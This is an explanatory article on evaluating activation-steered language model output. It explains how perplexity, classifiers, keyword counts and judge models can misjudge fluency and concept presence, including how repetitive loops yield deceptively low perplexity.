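# Perplexity, classifiers and keyword counts as measures of steered text quality

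## Steering and what its scores must measure

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers inside the model while it generates text, without retraining it. Researchers use it to push text towards or away from a concept, which may be a topic such as weddings, an emotion such as joy, or a behaviour such as refusing requests. They then need to check whether the steering worked and how it affected the writing. Reading every output is slow, so many studies use automatic scores as proxies for a careful reader's judgement. The usual ones are perplexity (how predictable a text is to a language model), classifiers that detect sentiment or toxic language, and counts of chosen keywords. These proxies can be wrong in different ways.

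### How steering works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model has a stack of layers between input and output, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. Later layers compute their own activations from these, so a change in one layer can change the words the model produces.

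Steering rests on the hypothesis that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. A common recipe for finding such a direction is to run the model on texts that express the concept and on texts that do not, average the activations of each set at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, did this with 500 texts on each side. If h is an activation and v is the direction, steering replaces h with

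h + αv

while the model runs. The multiplier α is the steering strength.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) asked a chat model whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year, and steered it towards short-sightedness. Where the answer names its choice, the unsteered model's most likely tokens were "option" (0.39), "latter" (0.31) and "wait" (0.14). After steering, they were "latter" and "immediate", at 0.39 each. The text that Pres and colleagues sampled happened to contain "latter", so the steering looked like a failure, but another sample could easily have contained "immediate". One output is therefore poor evidence about a steered model. Evaluating one takes many samples, which is a large part of why scores that take little effort to compute are attractive.

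### What happens as the strength rises

A very small α has no visible effect, a moderate one brings out the concept, and a large one degrades the text. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had people rate texts from a Llama-3 model steered towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35. On a scale from 0 to 7, average perceived disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 across those strengths and fear from 0.85 to 4.80, while surprise did not respond. A strength of about 0.15 brought out the emotion and left the text comprehensible. Pilot texts above 0.35 were so often badly degraded that the researchers excluded them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues in which both GPT-4 and human readers also found that large strengths degraded open-ended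 text.

Steered text can change abruptly as strength increases. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered GPT-2 from aggressive towards calm text, and an emotion classifier's probability for anger dropped from 0.945 to 0.041 between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02. At high strengths, above the useful range, some of Jeong's models still wrote coherently, some became repetitive and some became incoherent. A model's architecture predicted which of these happened better than its size did.

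Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer an explanation for the useful middle range. They analysed a simplified model in which each concept is a set of words, and proved that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words inside it. In a middle range of α, the "sweet spot", the concept's words are therefore favoured but the probability is still spread over many of them. Past that range, only the few tokens most strongly tied to the concept keep gaining probability.

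The end state is more extreme in a full-sized model, where the output depends only on v and no longer on the prompt. Just before computing token probabilities, the model rescales its final activation to a standard size. Once αv is far larger than everything else in the sum, this rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" direction included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and under a "math" direction "algebra" and "Pythagorean". For some concepts and layers, over a range of strengths, a hyphen or a full stop was the most likely token instead, and the output degenerated without mentioning the concept.

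Even weak steering usually does some harm. In the same analysis, the model's average prediction error on ordinary text grows with the square of α near zero, and measurements on real models showed the same U-shape. But this is an average over general text, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that some weak interventions slightly improved scores on tasks unrelated to the concept.

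Steering strengths do not transfer between studies. Diallo and colleagues changed every layer at once, Jeong scaled the direction to the size of the activations, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues changed a single layer, so strengths of 0.15, 0.02 and 200 are not on the same scale. Anyone who steers a new model has to search again for a strength that works well, and score each one they try.

### Concept, fluency and prompt

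A score for steered text must measure three separate things: whether the concept is present, whether the text is fluent (natural and well formed, whatever its content), and whether it still answers the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "Describe a sound" and the steering target is "carrot". An invented output might read:

> Store carrots in damp sand and they will stay crisp until March.

The sentence clearly contains the concept and is good English, but it has nothing to do with a sound. Other outputs fail in different ways. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, quote a steered model that repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which has the concept but no fluency. They also found that steering barely affected instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Those outputs were fluent and on topic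 but contained hardly more of the concept than before, so a study that scored only fluency would have ranked them at the top.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares steering methods, turned the three questions into three ratings of 0, 1 or 2 and combined them with a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/F + 1/I)

Here C is concept presence, F is fluency and I is relevance to the instruction. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any of the three is 0. The sentence about storing carrots would get C = 2, F = 2 and I = 0, so its overall score would be 0, while its ordinary average would be 1.33. The harmonic mean fits the intuition that a text should fail overall if it fails any one test outright. However, an overall score of 0 doesn't show which test the text failed.

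The separate ratings are worth keeping because methods fail in different ways. On a small Gemma model, Yang and colleagues found that simple difference-of-means steering raised concept presence by 0.31 points and lowered fluency and relevance by about 0.26 points each. A learned method that adjusts its strength from token to token raised concept presence by 1.31 points and lowered fluency by only 0.07, but it lowered relevance by 0.48. Concept and fluency ratings alone would make the second method appear to do almost no damage to the text. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength steadily lowered the relevance rating, while the concept rating either kept rising or rose and then fell, depending on the layer.

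Two conditions apply to any score of steered text. Pres and colleagues argue that researchers should compare steered text with the same model's unsteered text, since a model may show the behaviour anyway. In the study by Diallo and colleagues, for example, joy reached 3.83 out of 7 at the highest steering strength but started at 2.57, so most of that score did not come from steering. Pres and colleagues also want researchers to score the kind of text the model will produce in use. They steered a model to be more willing to accept changes to its programming. It agreed to a change when choosing between answers (A) and (B), but not when replying in its own words.

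### Human raters, judge models and proxies

Human ratings are the most direct way to answer all three questions. Diallo and colleagues recruited native English speakers online and first tested whether they could recognise emotions in text. The 190 people in the final sample each read 48 texts and rated every one for six emotions and for comprehensibility. They took 65 minutes on average and were paid £7.50 each. In total, the ratings cost £1,425 for about 800 distinct texts with ten raters each, or roughly £1.75 a text. Smaller studies often do without outside raters. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers each compared 200 pairs of texts. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, so human ratings do not provide a single right answer about emotional tone.

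A judge model is a language model that rates text instead of a person. The researcher writes a prompt that defines one criterion, explains what scores of 0, 1 and 2 mean, and includes the text to be rated. In the fluency prompt, the researcher tells the judge to ignore relevance, and in the concept prompt, to ignore grammar, so that the ratings stay separate. Small details of the prompt can affect the ratings. Wu and colleagues had the judge explain its rating before giving a number. Macocco and colleagues asked for the number first, which brought the ratings closer to those of people and cut the judge's output from about 150 tokens to 10.

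That saving mattered because Macocco and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of texts to rate. At £1.75 each, human ratings for 200,000 texts would cost £350,000. A judge model is far cheaper, but they considered only very large models reliable judges, and those are expensive to run at that scale. Their judge's safety training also often kept it from rating relevance when the prompts were toxic.

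Proxies are cheaper still, and many run in seconds on an ordinary computer. They are also easier to repeat, because a word count gives the same result every time, whereas a commercial judge model can change or disappear between studies. The simplest proxies are also easier to interpret. If a text scores badly because half of its words are "carrot", anyone can see why, but readers have to guess why a judge gave a text 0.

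The table lists the common proxies and what each is meant to measure. Some use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

| Proxy | What it computes | Question it is meant to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the tokens are, on average, under a language model | Is the text fluent? |
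| Type-token ratio | Different words divided by total words | Is the text fluent, in the sense of not repeating itself? |
| Sentiment, emotion or toxicity classifier | Probability that the text belongs to a class | Is the concept present? |
| Keyword count | Occurrences of words from a fixed list | Is the concept present? |
| Concept similarity | Cosine similarity between the concept's name and the text | Is the concept present? |
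| Refusal phrase list | Whether the text contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot" | Is the concept present, where the concept is refusal? |
| Instruction similarity | Cosine similarity between the prompt and the text | Does the text answer the prompt? |

The last heading includes "meant to" because these scores may not measure what they are intended to. Perplexity is the standard check on fluency in steering studies, but it did not track judged fluency at all in Macocco and colleagues' experiments. Instruction similarity also has an obvious flaw. When asked to "Tell a secret", one of their unsteered models replied that it had no secrets to share, which is very close to the wording of the prompt but does not do what it asks.

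### Measuring agreement

Researchers test how far a proxy can be trusted by comparing it with human or judge ratings of the same texts. Four statistics recur in these comparisons.

Spearman correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of a set of items. It ranks the items by each score and correlates the ranks, giving 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. It doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a proxy can have a correlation of 1 with the score it stands in for and still exaggerate every difference.

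Cohen's kappa measures how often two raters give the same label, after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two raters label 100 texts as fluent or not. They agree on "fluent" for 70 texts and on "not fluent" for 10, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. Raw agreement is 0.80. But each rater said "fluent" 80 times, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the texts. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they filled:

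κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

An agreement of 80% is fairly weak here, because most of the texts were fluent and raters would often agree by chance. For ratings of 0, 1 and 2, researchers often use linear kappa, which counts a one-point disagreement as half as bad as a two-point disagreement. By a common convention, values above 0.60 show substantial agreement.

Sensitivity and specificity apply to proxies that give a yes-or-no answer. Sensitivity is the share of texts with the property that the proxy flags, and specificity is the share of texts without the property that it does not flag. Both can be fairly high even when the measured rate is far from the true one. For example, if 50 of 1,000 texts are toxic, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 40 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones. The measured toxicity rate is then 13.5%, while the true rate is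 5%.

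## How perplexity is computed on steered text

Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity in 1977 to measure the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. It later became the usual fluency check for methods that control what a language model writes. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) followed that convention in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* when they compared their steering method with older techniques. Their "disfluency" table lists 22.1 for FUDGE, a 2021 method in which a classifier adjusts the probability of each next token. But papers differ in which model they use to compute perplexity, which text they score, and how they average the results, and these choices can change the number more than the steering does.

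### The formula

A scoring model reads a finished text from left to right. At each position, the calculation keeps only the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T )

Suppose a scoring model gives the four tokens of "The bride wore white" the probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. Their negative logarithms are 2.30, 4.61, 1.61 and 0.69, which add up to 9.21. The average is 2.30, and the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. A model that spread its probability evenly over 10 tokens at every step would also have a perplexity of 10, so perplexity is roughly the average number of tokens the model is choosing between.

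The average before the last step, 2.30 here, is the cross-entropy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cross-entropy instead of perplexity because it is easier to interpret as steering strength rises.

A single improbable token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. If the sentence ended in "carrots", with a probability of 0.0001, its perplexity would be 84 instead of 10. The same substitution in a 100-token text would raise perplexity by only about 9%.

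### Which model does the scoring

The simplest model to compute perplexity with is the one that wrote the text, with the steering turned off. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering at the Source*, after steering two chat models towards six personas, including an evil one and a humorous one. They fed each response back into the unsteered model and averaged the log probabilities of its tokens. This needs no second model, but it measures how far the text is from what the model would normally write, and successful steering increases that distance too.

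In *In-Context Editing*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied knowledge editing, where researchers change a model's weights to give it a new fact. They measured the perplexity of the edited model's text under the original model, and treated it as a sign of both language quality and drift. They noted that the new fact could itself raise the perplexity.

Steered text can have higher perplexity while expressing more of the intended value, with no visible loss of fluency. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) describes steering a small Llama model to emphasise one value, such as social equity, in its answers to questions about climate. When the researchers also instructed the model to emphasise that value, the median perplexity under the unsteered model rose from 2.48 to 2.79. A score for how selectively the answers emphasised the chosen value rose from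 12.88% to 37.25%, and a judge model's average fluency rating hardly changed, from 3.97 to 4.01 out of 5.

Researchers must turn the steering off before computing perplexity. A model steered towards weddings assigns a higher probability to sentences about weddings than it did before, so its perplexity on its own output would be misleadingly low.

The alternative is to score the text with an independent model. Macocco and colleagues used OLMo2-13B for every text, reasoning that nobody knew in advance how each method had changed the steered model's probabilities. Turner and colleagues used OpenAI's davinci-002. An independent model also allows the output of several models to be compared on one scale. Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026) used perplexity this way in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, a study of text evaluation unrelated to steering, with GPT-2, from 2019, as the scoring model.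 However, an independent model's probabilities reflect its own training, so a small, old model may give a low probability to correct text in a style it learned poorly.

Changing the scoring model can also change how the text is split into tokens, which affects perplexity because it is averaged per token. Suppose two scoring models give a text the same total probability, with a negative natural logarithm of 60. If one splits the text into 20 tokens and the other into 24, the first gives a perplexity of exp(60/20), or about 20, and the second gives exp(60/24), or about 12.

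Perplexity varies widely between papers even for unsteered text. The unsteered mean in the climate study was 2.27, while Turner and colleagues report 6.3 for a larger Llama model and 8.9 for OPT, an older model from Meta. The climate study's mean is very low partly because the small Llama model scored its own output, which it had written by choosing the most probable token at every step. These differences are not evidence that one model writes better than another.

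### Whether the scoring model sees the prompt

The sentence about storing carrots, given in reply to "Describe a sound", would be an ordinary opening for a piece about gardening if scored without the prompt. With the prompt as context, "Store carrots" is a very unlikely way to begin, so the perplexity goes up. Including the prompt therefore mixes relevance into a score meant to measure fluency, but if it is left out, fluent answers can score well even when they are irrelevant.

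Recent papers differ in whether they give the scoring model the prompt. Turner and colleagues included it. In the climate study, the scoring model received only the response, cut off at 1,024 tokens, without the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the model's.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* computes perplexity with the unsteered model, which is given a system prompt, the question and then the steered response. The system prompt produces the aligned behaviour that the steering aims at, such as honesty, so a response should be penalised less just for showing that behaviour. For comparison, the paper also computes the perplexity of the unsteered model's own response under the same prompt. This is fairer than comparing with a response to the question alone, because both texts answer the same request.

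When the scoring model reads the prompt, the average should still cover only the response, as it did for Izawa and colleagues. Suppose the prompt and the response have 50 tokens each, and steering raises the response's cross-entropy from 2 to 4 while the prompt's stays at 2. The perplexity of the response rises from 7.4 to 54.6, but the perplexity over all 100 tokens rises only to 20.1, because the steered model did not write half of them.

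### How to average over many texts

An evaluation produces hundreds of perplexities, but a paper usually reports one number. This can be the mean or median perplexity of the texts, or a perplexity pooled over all their tokens. Pooling adds up the negative log probabilities of the tokens in all the texts, divides by the total number of tokens, and then takes the exponential once.

The table shows all three for ten invented outputs. An intact output has a perplexity of 10 and a collapsed one has 1,000. Every output has 100 tokens unless the table lists a different length.

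| Outputs | Mean | Median | Pooled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten intact | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine intact, one collapsed | 109 | 10 | 15.8 |
| Nine intact, one collapsed after only 10 tokens | 109 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Six intact, four collapsed | 406 | 10 | 63.1 |

One collapsed text raises the mean to 109, which is not close to the perplexity of any of the ten texts. The median, by contrast, can hide collapses, since it stays at 10 even when four of the ten outputs have collapsed. Pooling falls between the two, but it weights texts by length, so an output that breaks off early barely affects the average. An empty output has no tokens and therefore no perplexity, so if a researcher drops it without reporting it, the score won't reflect that steering failure.

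*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that average perplexity rose after steering on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations, and attributes the rise mainly to a spike in one model, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that steering had slightly harmed every model.

Reporting the median alongside the mean is an easy way to check whether a few extreme texts are distorting the average. In the climate study, ordinary steering had a mean perplexity of 2.48 and a median of 2.36, while a corrected version, designed to stop one value from changing others, had a mean of 2.60 and a median of 2.55. The mean and median are close in both cases, so a few extreme texts probably don't explain the difference between the two methods. Under strong steering, where some outputs collapse and others do not, reporting the share of texts above some high perplexity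 would be even better.

### Raw values and ratios

In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) steered models to write comments that expressed particular human values. They report a perplexity of 16.05 for the steered text and 13.98 for the unsteered baseline, and conclude that steering did minimal damage. The ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity is 1.15. In Turner and colleagues' experiment on reducing toxicity, the ratio was 1.55 for OPT (8.9 to 13.8) and 1.06 for Llama-3 (6.3 to 6.7).

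Ratios are easier to compare across studies than raw values, because a scoring model that gives low probabilities to all text raises both the numerator and the denominator, though the effect cancels only partly. If the scoring model is the unsteered original, the baseline text is its own writing and tends to have unusually low perplexity, which makes the ratio look worse.

Neither 16.05 nor 1.15 shows how the change was spread over the texts. Every comment may have become slightly less probable, or most may have stayed the same while a few became incoherent. Other figures from Zheng and colleagues suggest that the damage was uneven, since the share of gibberish ranged from zero for text steered towards spirituality to 11.8% for text steered towards truthfulness.

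There are also two ways to compute the ratio. Suppose steering raises perplexity from 5 to 10 on one prompt and leaves it at 50 on another. The ratio of the two means is 60/55, or 1.09. The mean of the two ratios is (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5. The second method gives each prompt equal weight and is usually closer to what a reader wants to know. However, a few prompts with very low baselines can dominate it.

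The comparison also depends on which steered texts are included. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of steering verb tense and aspect, reports the relative change in perplexity for the best configuration of each method on each task. The increase was minor in 8 of 14 cases for a Llama model and 11 of 14 for a Qwen model. Those configurations were selected by a search over layers and strengths, so the figures describe well-tuned steering rather than a first attempt.

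Qi and colleagues evaluated editing methods that insert new facts. To allow for the novelty of each fact, they divided the perplexity of the text that follows it by the perplexity of the prompt and the fact together. A similar correction could help in steering, where the target concept may be improbable in its context. But one editing method had a very low ratio even though it had mostly failed to insert the facts. A low ratio can simply mean that the intervention did little, so it should be reported with a measure of whether the concept is present.

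Raw perplexity values are riskiest to compare when they come from different papers. Turner and colleagues took several of their comparison figures from earlier work and left out one rival method partly because its perplexity of 54.6 was "too high for practical use". Such a threshold is meaningful only if all the papers used the same scoring model, context and averaging method.

### Steered output and fixed reference text

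The perplexities so far are all measured on text that a steered model wrote. Some papers instead keep the steering on and have the model score a fixed text from another source. Both quantities are called perplexity, but they can move in opposite directions.

Turner and colleagues measured perplexity on existing text to check what a "weddings" direction did to GPT-2-XL. They took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and split them into sentences. They then divided the steered model's perplexity on those sentences by the unsteered model's. The ratio fell as the wedding content rose and stayed about the same on unrelated text. Most of the tokens whose probability rose furthest were also related to weddings. These results showed, without any text generated by the steered model, that the direction had the intended meaning and little effect on unrelated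 text.

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to look for harm. In a first trial, they steered a small Gemma model with a feature related to French. Of the texts they sampled, a French one gained the most probability and a Dutch one lost the most.

Hao and colleagues' main experiment used Llama 3 8B, a chat model, and steered it towards traits such as honesty and power-seeking at a strength of 1. The first set of questions came from existing yes-or-no items about model behaviour, and another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the second. Web text would have been a poor reference for a chat model, and they had no ideal answers to the questions, so they used the unsteered model's answers. For each steering direction and topic, they computed the relative change in perplexity when the steered model scored those answers.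 Perplexity got worse on almost all topics in the first set, and there were no detectable improvements in the second. They published these changes as plots and centred the first by column, so it is better for comparing steering directions than for reading off the size of the rise.

Hao and colleagues conclude that steering vectors harm the model's performance even at a small strength. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that steering changed the model's answers, which is its purpose. A rise in perplexity was almost certain, because on average no other model can give a text a lower cross-entropy than the model that generated it. The difference between the two cross-entropies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is never negative. Hao and colleagues describe their measure as an approximation to it. The rise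 therefore doesn't show whether the new answers are worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same 8B model scored 3.7% above its baseline at a strength of 2 when the direction came from 89 examples, and 30.7% below it when the direction came from one.

The two perplexities can disagree. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2, and steering changes these to 0.95 and 0.05. The original model's perplexity on its own answers is 1.65.

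- The steered model's perplexity on the original model's answers is 1.90, because it gives too little probability to the "no" answers.
- The original model's perplexity on the steered model's answers is 1.34, because more of them are now "yes", the answer it already favoured.

The same intervention looks harmful by one measure and beneficial by the other. The perplexity of steered output can also fall below the unsteered level, because steering sometimes makes the output more predictable, for instance by making it repetitive.

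Reference-text perplexity has practical advantages. Every steering strength is tested on the same text, so the comparison has no sampling noise, and researchers can choose text unrelated to the concept to look for side effects. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards and away from deception and measured its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Strengths above 1.0 in either direction produced high perplexity on the articles and also lowered a judge model's coherence ratings for the steered responses, so in this case perplexity on the fixed text was a useful warning sign of problems in the model's own writing.

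A steered model's perplexity on existing text cannot reliably show whether the model's own writing will break down, because the model never has to continue from its own words. At every position, the preceding text is from an intact article or answer. A model could predict each next word of an article fairly well and still fall into a loop once it starts writing, when one odd word leads to another.

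Output perplexity is computed on the steered text, including any that has become incoherent, but it may still miss the loss of coherence. In the persona experiments by Izawa and colleagues, coherence collapsed sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. Output perplexity roughly followed this pattern for the Llama model, but for the Qwen model it rose by a similar amount in both directions.

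## Why repetitive text gets low perplexity and good text can get high perplexity

A text has low perplexity when each token is easy to predict from the tokens before it, and text that repeats the same phrase is among the easiest to predict. Once the phrase has appeared several times, the scoring model assigns a high probability to each repeat. Each further token then adds almost nothing to the total loss (the sum of the negative log probabilities) but still increases the token count by one. Perplexity falls because it depends on the average loss per token, which is the total divided by that count.

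Suppose a steered model writes 20 ordinary tokens with a loss of 3.0 each, then gets stuck in a loop where each token has a loss of 0.05. The ordinary tokens alone have a perplexity of exp(3.0), or 20.1. After 80 looping tokens, the total loss is 60 + 4 = 64, the average over all 100 tokens is 0.64, and the perplexity is exp(0.64), or 1.9.

| Looping tokens after the 20 ordinary ones | Average loss | Perplexity |
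|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 480 | 0.17 | 1.2 |

The output gets worse from row to row while its perplexity score improves. The maximum output length therefore affects the score, because the longer a collapsed model runs, the more fluent its text looks by this measure.

### How models predict repeats

Most readers can guess the next word after "I love oranges. I love", and so can a language model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, took 1,000 sentences from each of three sources, and fed the model each sentence 100 times in a row. At the first repeat, more than 90% of the tokens already had a higher probability than in the original sentence. The probabilities then rose almost continuously until they levelled off. The effect appeared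 even in strings of random tokens, but probabilities rose faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

Other researchers have found the same feedback in very different models. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had already seen it in GPT-2 for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, regardless of length. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that ten repeats raised a sentence's probability in every model tested, including OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and that a single repeated token was enough to start the process. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes something similar in models that listen and talk at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into a conversation, the more often the model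 said it over the next 20 seconds.

Researchers understand part of the mechanism. Attention heads are model components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some of them, called induction heads, copy earlier text. If the current token is A, and A appeared earlier followed by B, an induction head raises the probability of B. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that models lost the ability to copy text word for word when researchers switched such heads off.

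Copying gets harder over long distances. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that standard models predicted the second half of a repeated random sequence less well as the distance to the first half grew. At a sequence length of 2,048 tokens, one of them did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. A loop usually repeats within a few words, so distance hardly affects it. A paragraph repeated a thousand tokens later might lower perplexity much less than a loop does.

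Researchers disagree somewhat about why models write loops. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute loops mainly to the standard training objective, which scores only next-token predictions and never a whole generated passage. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training data, and greatly reduced the loops by dropping attention to repeated words during training. Whatever the cause, a scoring model that has learned to copy from its context will predict a loop no matter which model wrote it, so switching to an independent scoring model doesn't remove the problem.

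### Repetition in unsteered text

The link between loops and low perplexity was well known before steering became common. Welleck and colleagues had a model continue human-written passages by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. On average, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

Holtzman and colleagues compared methods of choosing the next token. They used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, then computed the passages' perplexity under the same model. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

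| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the one with the highest total probability. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of most probable tokens that covers 95% of the probability. Unrestricted sampling draws from the whole vocabulary, and its output was often incoherent. The perplexity of human text lies between that of beam search's repetitive loops and that of incoherent text, so Holtzman and colleagues argued that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not as low as possible. Steering papers have not always followed this advice. *Angular Steering* (2025), for example,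 treats lower perplexity as a sign of more coherent text.

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) measured the relationship between repetition and perplexity more precisely in *Mirostat*, which introduces a method that adjusts the choice of tokens during generation to hold perplexity near a target. In 200-token texts from the smallest GPT-2, the share of repeated tokens fell almost linearly as cross-entropy (the base-2 logarithm of perplexity) rose. The curve was the same for every sampling method they tried, and larger models repeated slightly less at the same cross-entropy. Repeated sentences almost disappeared above a cross-entropy of about 2.5, which is a perplexity of about 5.7.

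Their samples all continue a passage about the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. One that kept repeating the same sentence about the Kriegsmarine's cipher had a cross-entropy of 1.47 (a perplexity of 2.8). The human continuation had a cross-entropy of 5.29 (a perplexity of 39), and an incoherent sample about extraterrestrial intelligence and the Birmingham police had 6.34 (a perplexity of 81).

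Basu and colleagues also asked 43 people to rate texts with cross-entropies of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5. Ratings for fluency, coherence and overall quality all peaked at 3, which is a perplexity of 8. This is good evidence that quality peaks at a middle value, but the exact value comes from one small model and one opening passage. The near-linear curve comes from unsteered text. Steering changes which words a model uses as well as how often it repeats them, so there is no reason to expect a steered model to stay on the same curve.

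### What happens when good text repeats its ending

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of 2,786 texts from WikiText-2, which draws on Wikipedia's best articles. The texts ranged from 3 to 481 tokens. They then damaged each text by repeating its last few tokens, which should worsen its score on any sound measure of fluency.

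| Repetition at the end of each text | Mean perplexity | Standard deviation | Texts whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | 3,546 | – |
| Last token, once | 235.4 | 1,333 | 70.2% |
| Last 10 tokens, once | 35.7 | 60 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens, 3 times | 14.4 | 8 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens, 12 times | 4.8 | 3 | 0% |

In the row for a single extra token, perplexity rose in 70% of the texts, as it should, yet the mean fell by 43%. A few texts with very high perplexities must have caused the drop. Perplexity cannot go below 1, so a standard deviation of 3,546 around a mean of 412 is possible only if some values are far above the rest. One extra predictable token can lower the perplexity of such a text by thousands, which outweighs small increases in the other texts.

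The fall from 412 to 4.8 therefore exaggerates what happened to a typical text. The last column is better evidence because it is a count, which outliers cannot distort. When the last 10 tokens were repeated 12 times, perplexity did not rise in any of the texts.

Length also accounts for some of the fall in perplexity. Most of the texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, while values became fairly stable beyond 100 tokens. Most tokens in a short text have little context before them, which makes them hard to predict. Wang and colleagues split a passage about the emperor Nero into two sentences, which had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9. Together, the sentences had a perplexity of only 60.6, because the first helps the model predict the second. If steering makes a model's answers shorter, their perplexity can go up even if the writing is just as good.

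When Wang and colleagues removed only the final punctuation mark from each text, the mean perplexity rose from 169.3 to 279.5. When they removed all punctuation, it rose to 690.2. (The starting mean is 169.3 rather than 412 because they filtered the texts differently for this test, which is another sign of how unstable these means are.) The change was largest for short texts. Steering studies often stop generation at a fixed number of tokens, so many outputs end mid-sentence without a full stop. It is worth checking that this happens equally often with and without steering.

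### Loops in steered text

Looping is a common way for steered text to fail, and *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) shows how it can mislead an experiment. The experiment tested steering as a watermark, a hidden signal that lets someone with the right key recognise machine-written text. The model would be steered in a secret direction whenever it wrote, and a detector would later look for traces of that direction in the activations the text produces. Nobody would use a watermark that ruins the text, so Pletenev capped the perplexity of steered text at 1.15 times that of unsteered text.

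Two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, answered 200 instructions three times each, in up to 150 tokens. Pletenev steered them towards formality, positive sentiment or complexity, and also in a random direction as a control. The strength was relative to the size of the activation, so a strength of 0.6 means that the added vector was 60% as long as the activation itself. The results for formality on Qwen were:

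| Steering strength | Perplexity ratio | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | too degenerate to score | – |

At a strength of 0.6, one watermarked completion in ten collapsed into a loop, such as "The singular and singularly singular singular", but the watermark still seemed successful on the other measures. Its perplexity ratio was just within the limit. Even after another program had paraphrased the text, the detector distinguished steered from unsteered text with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score for a standard watermark on the same model was 0.71.

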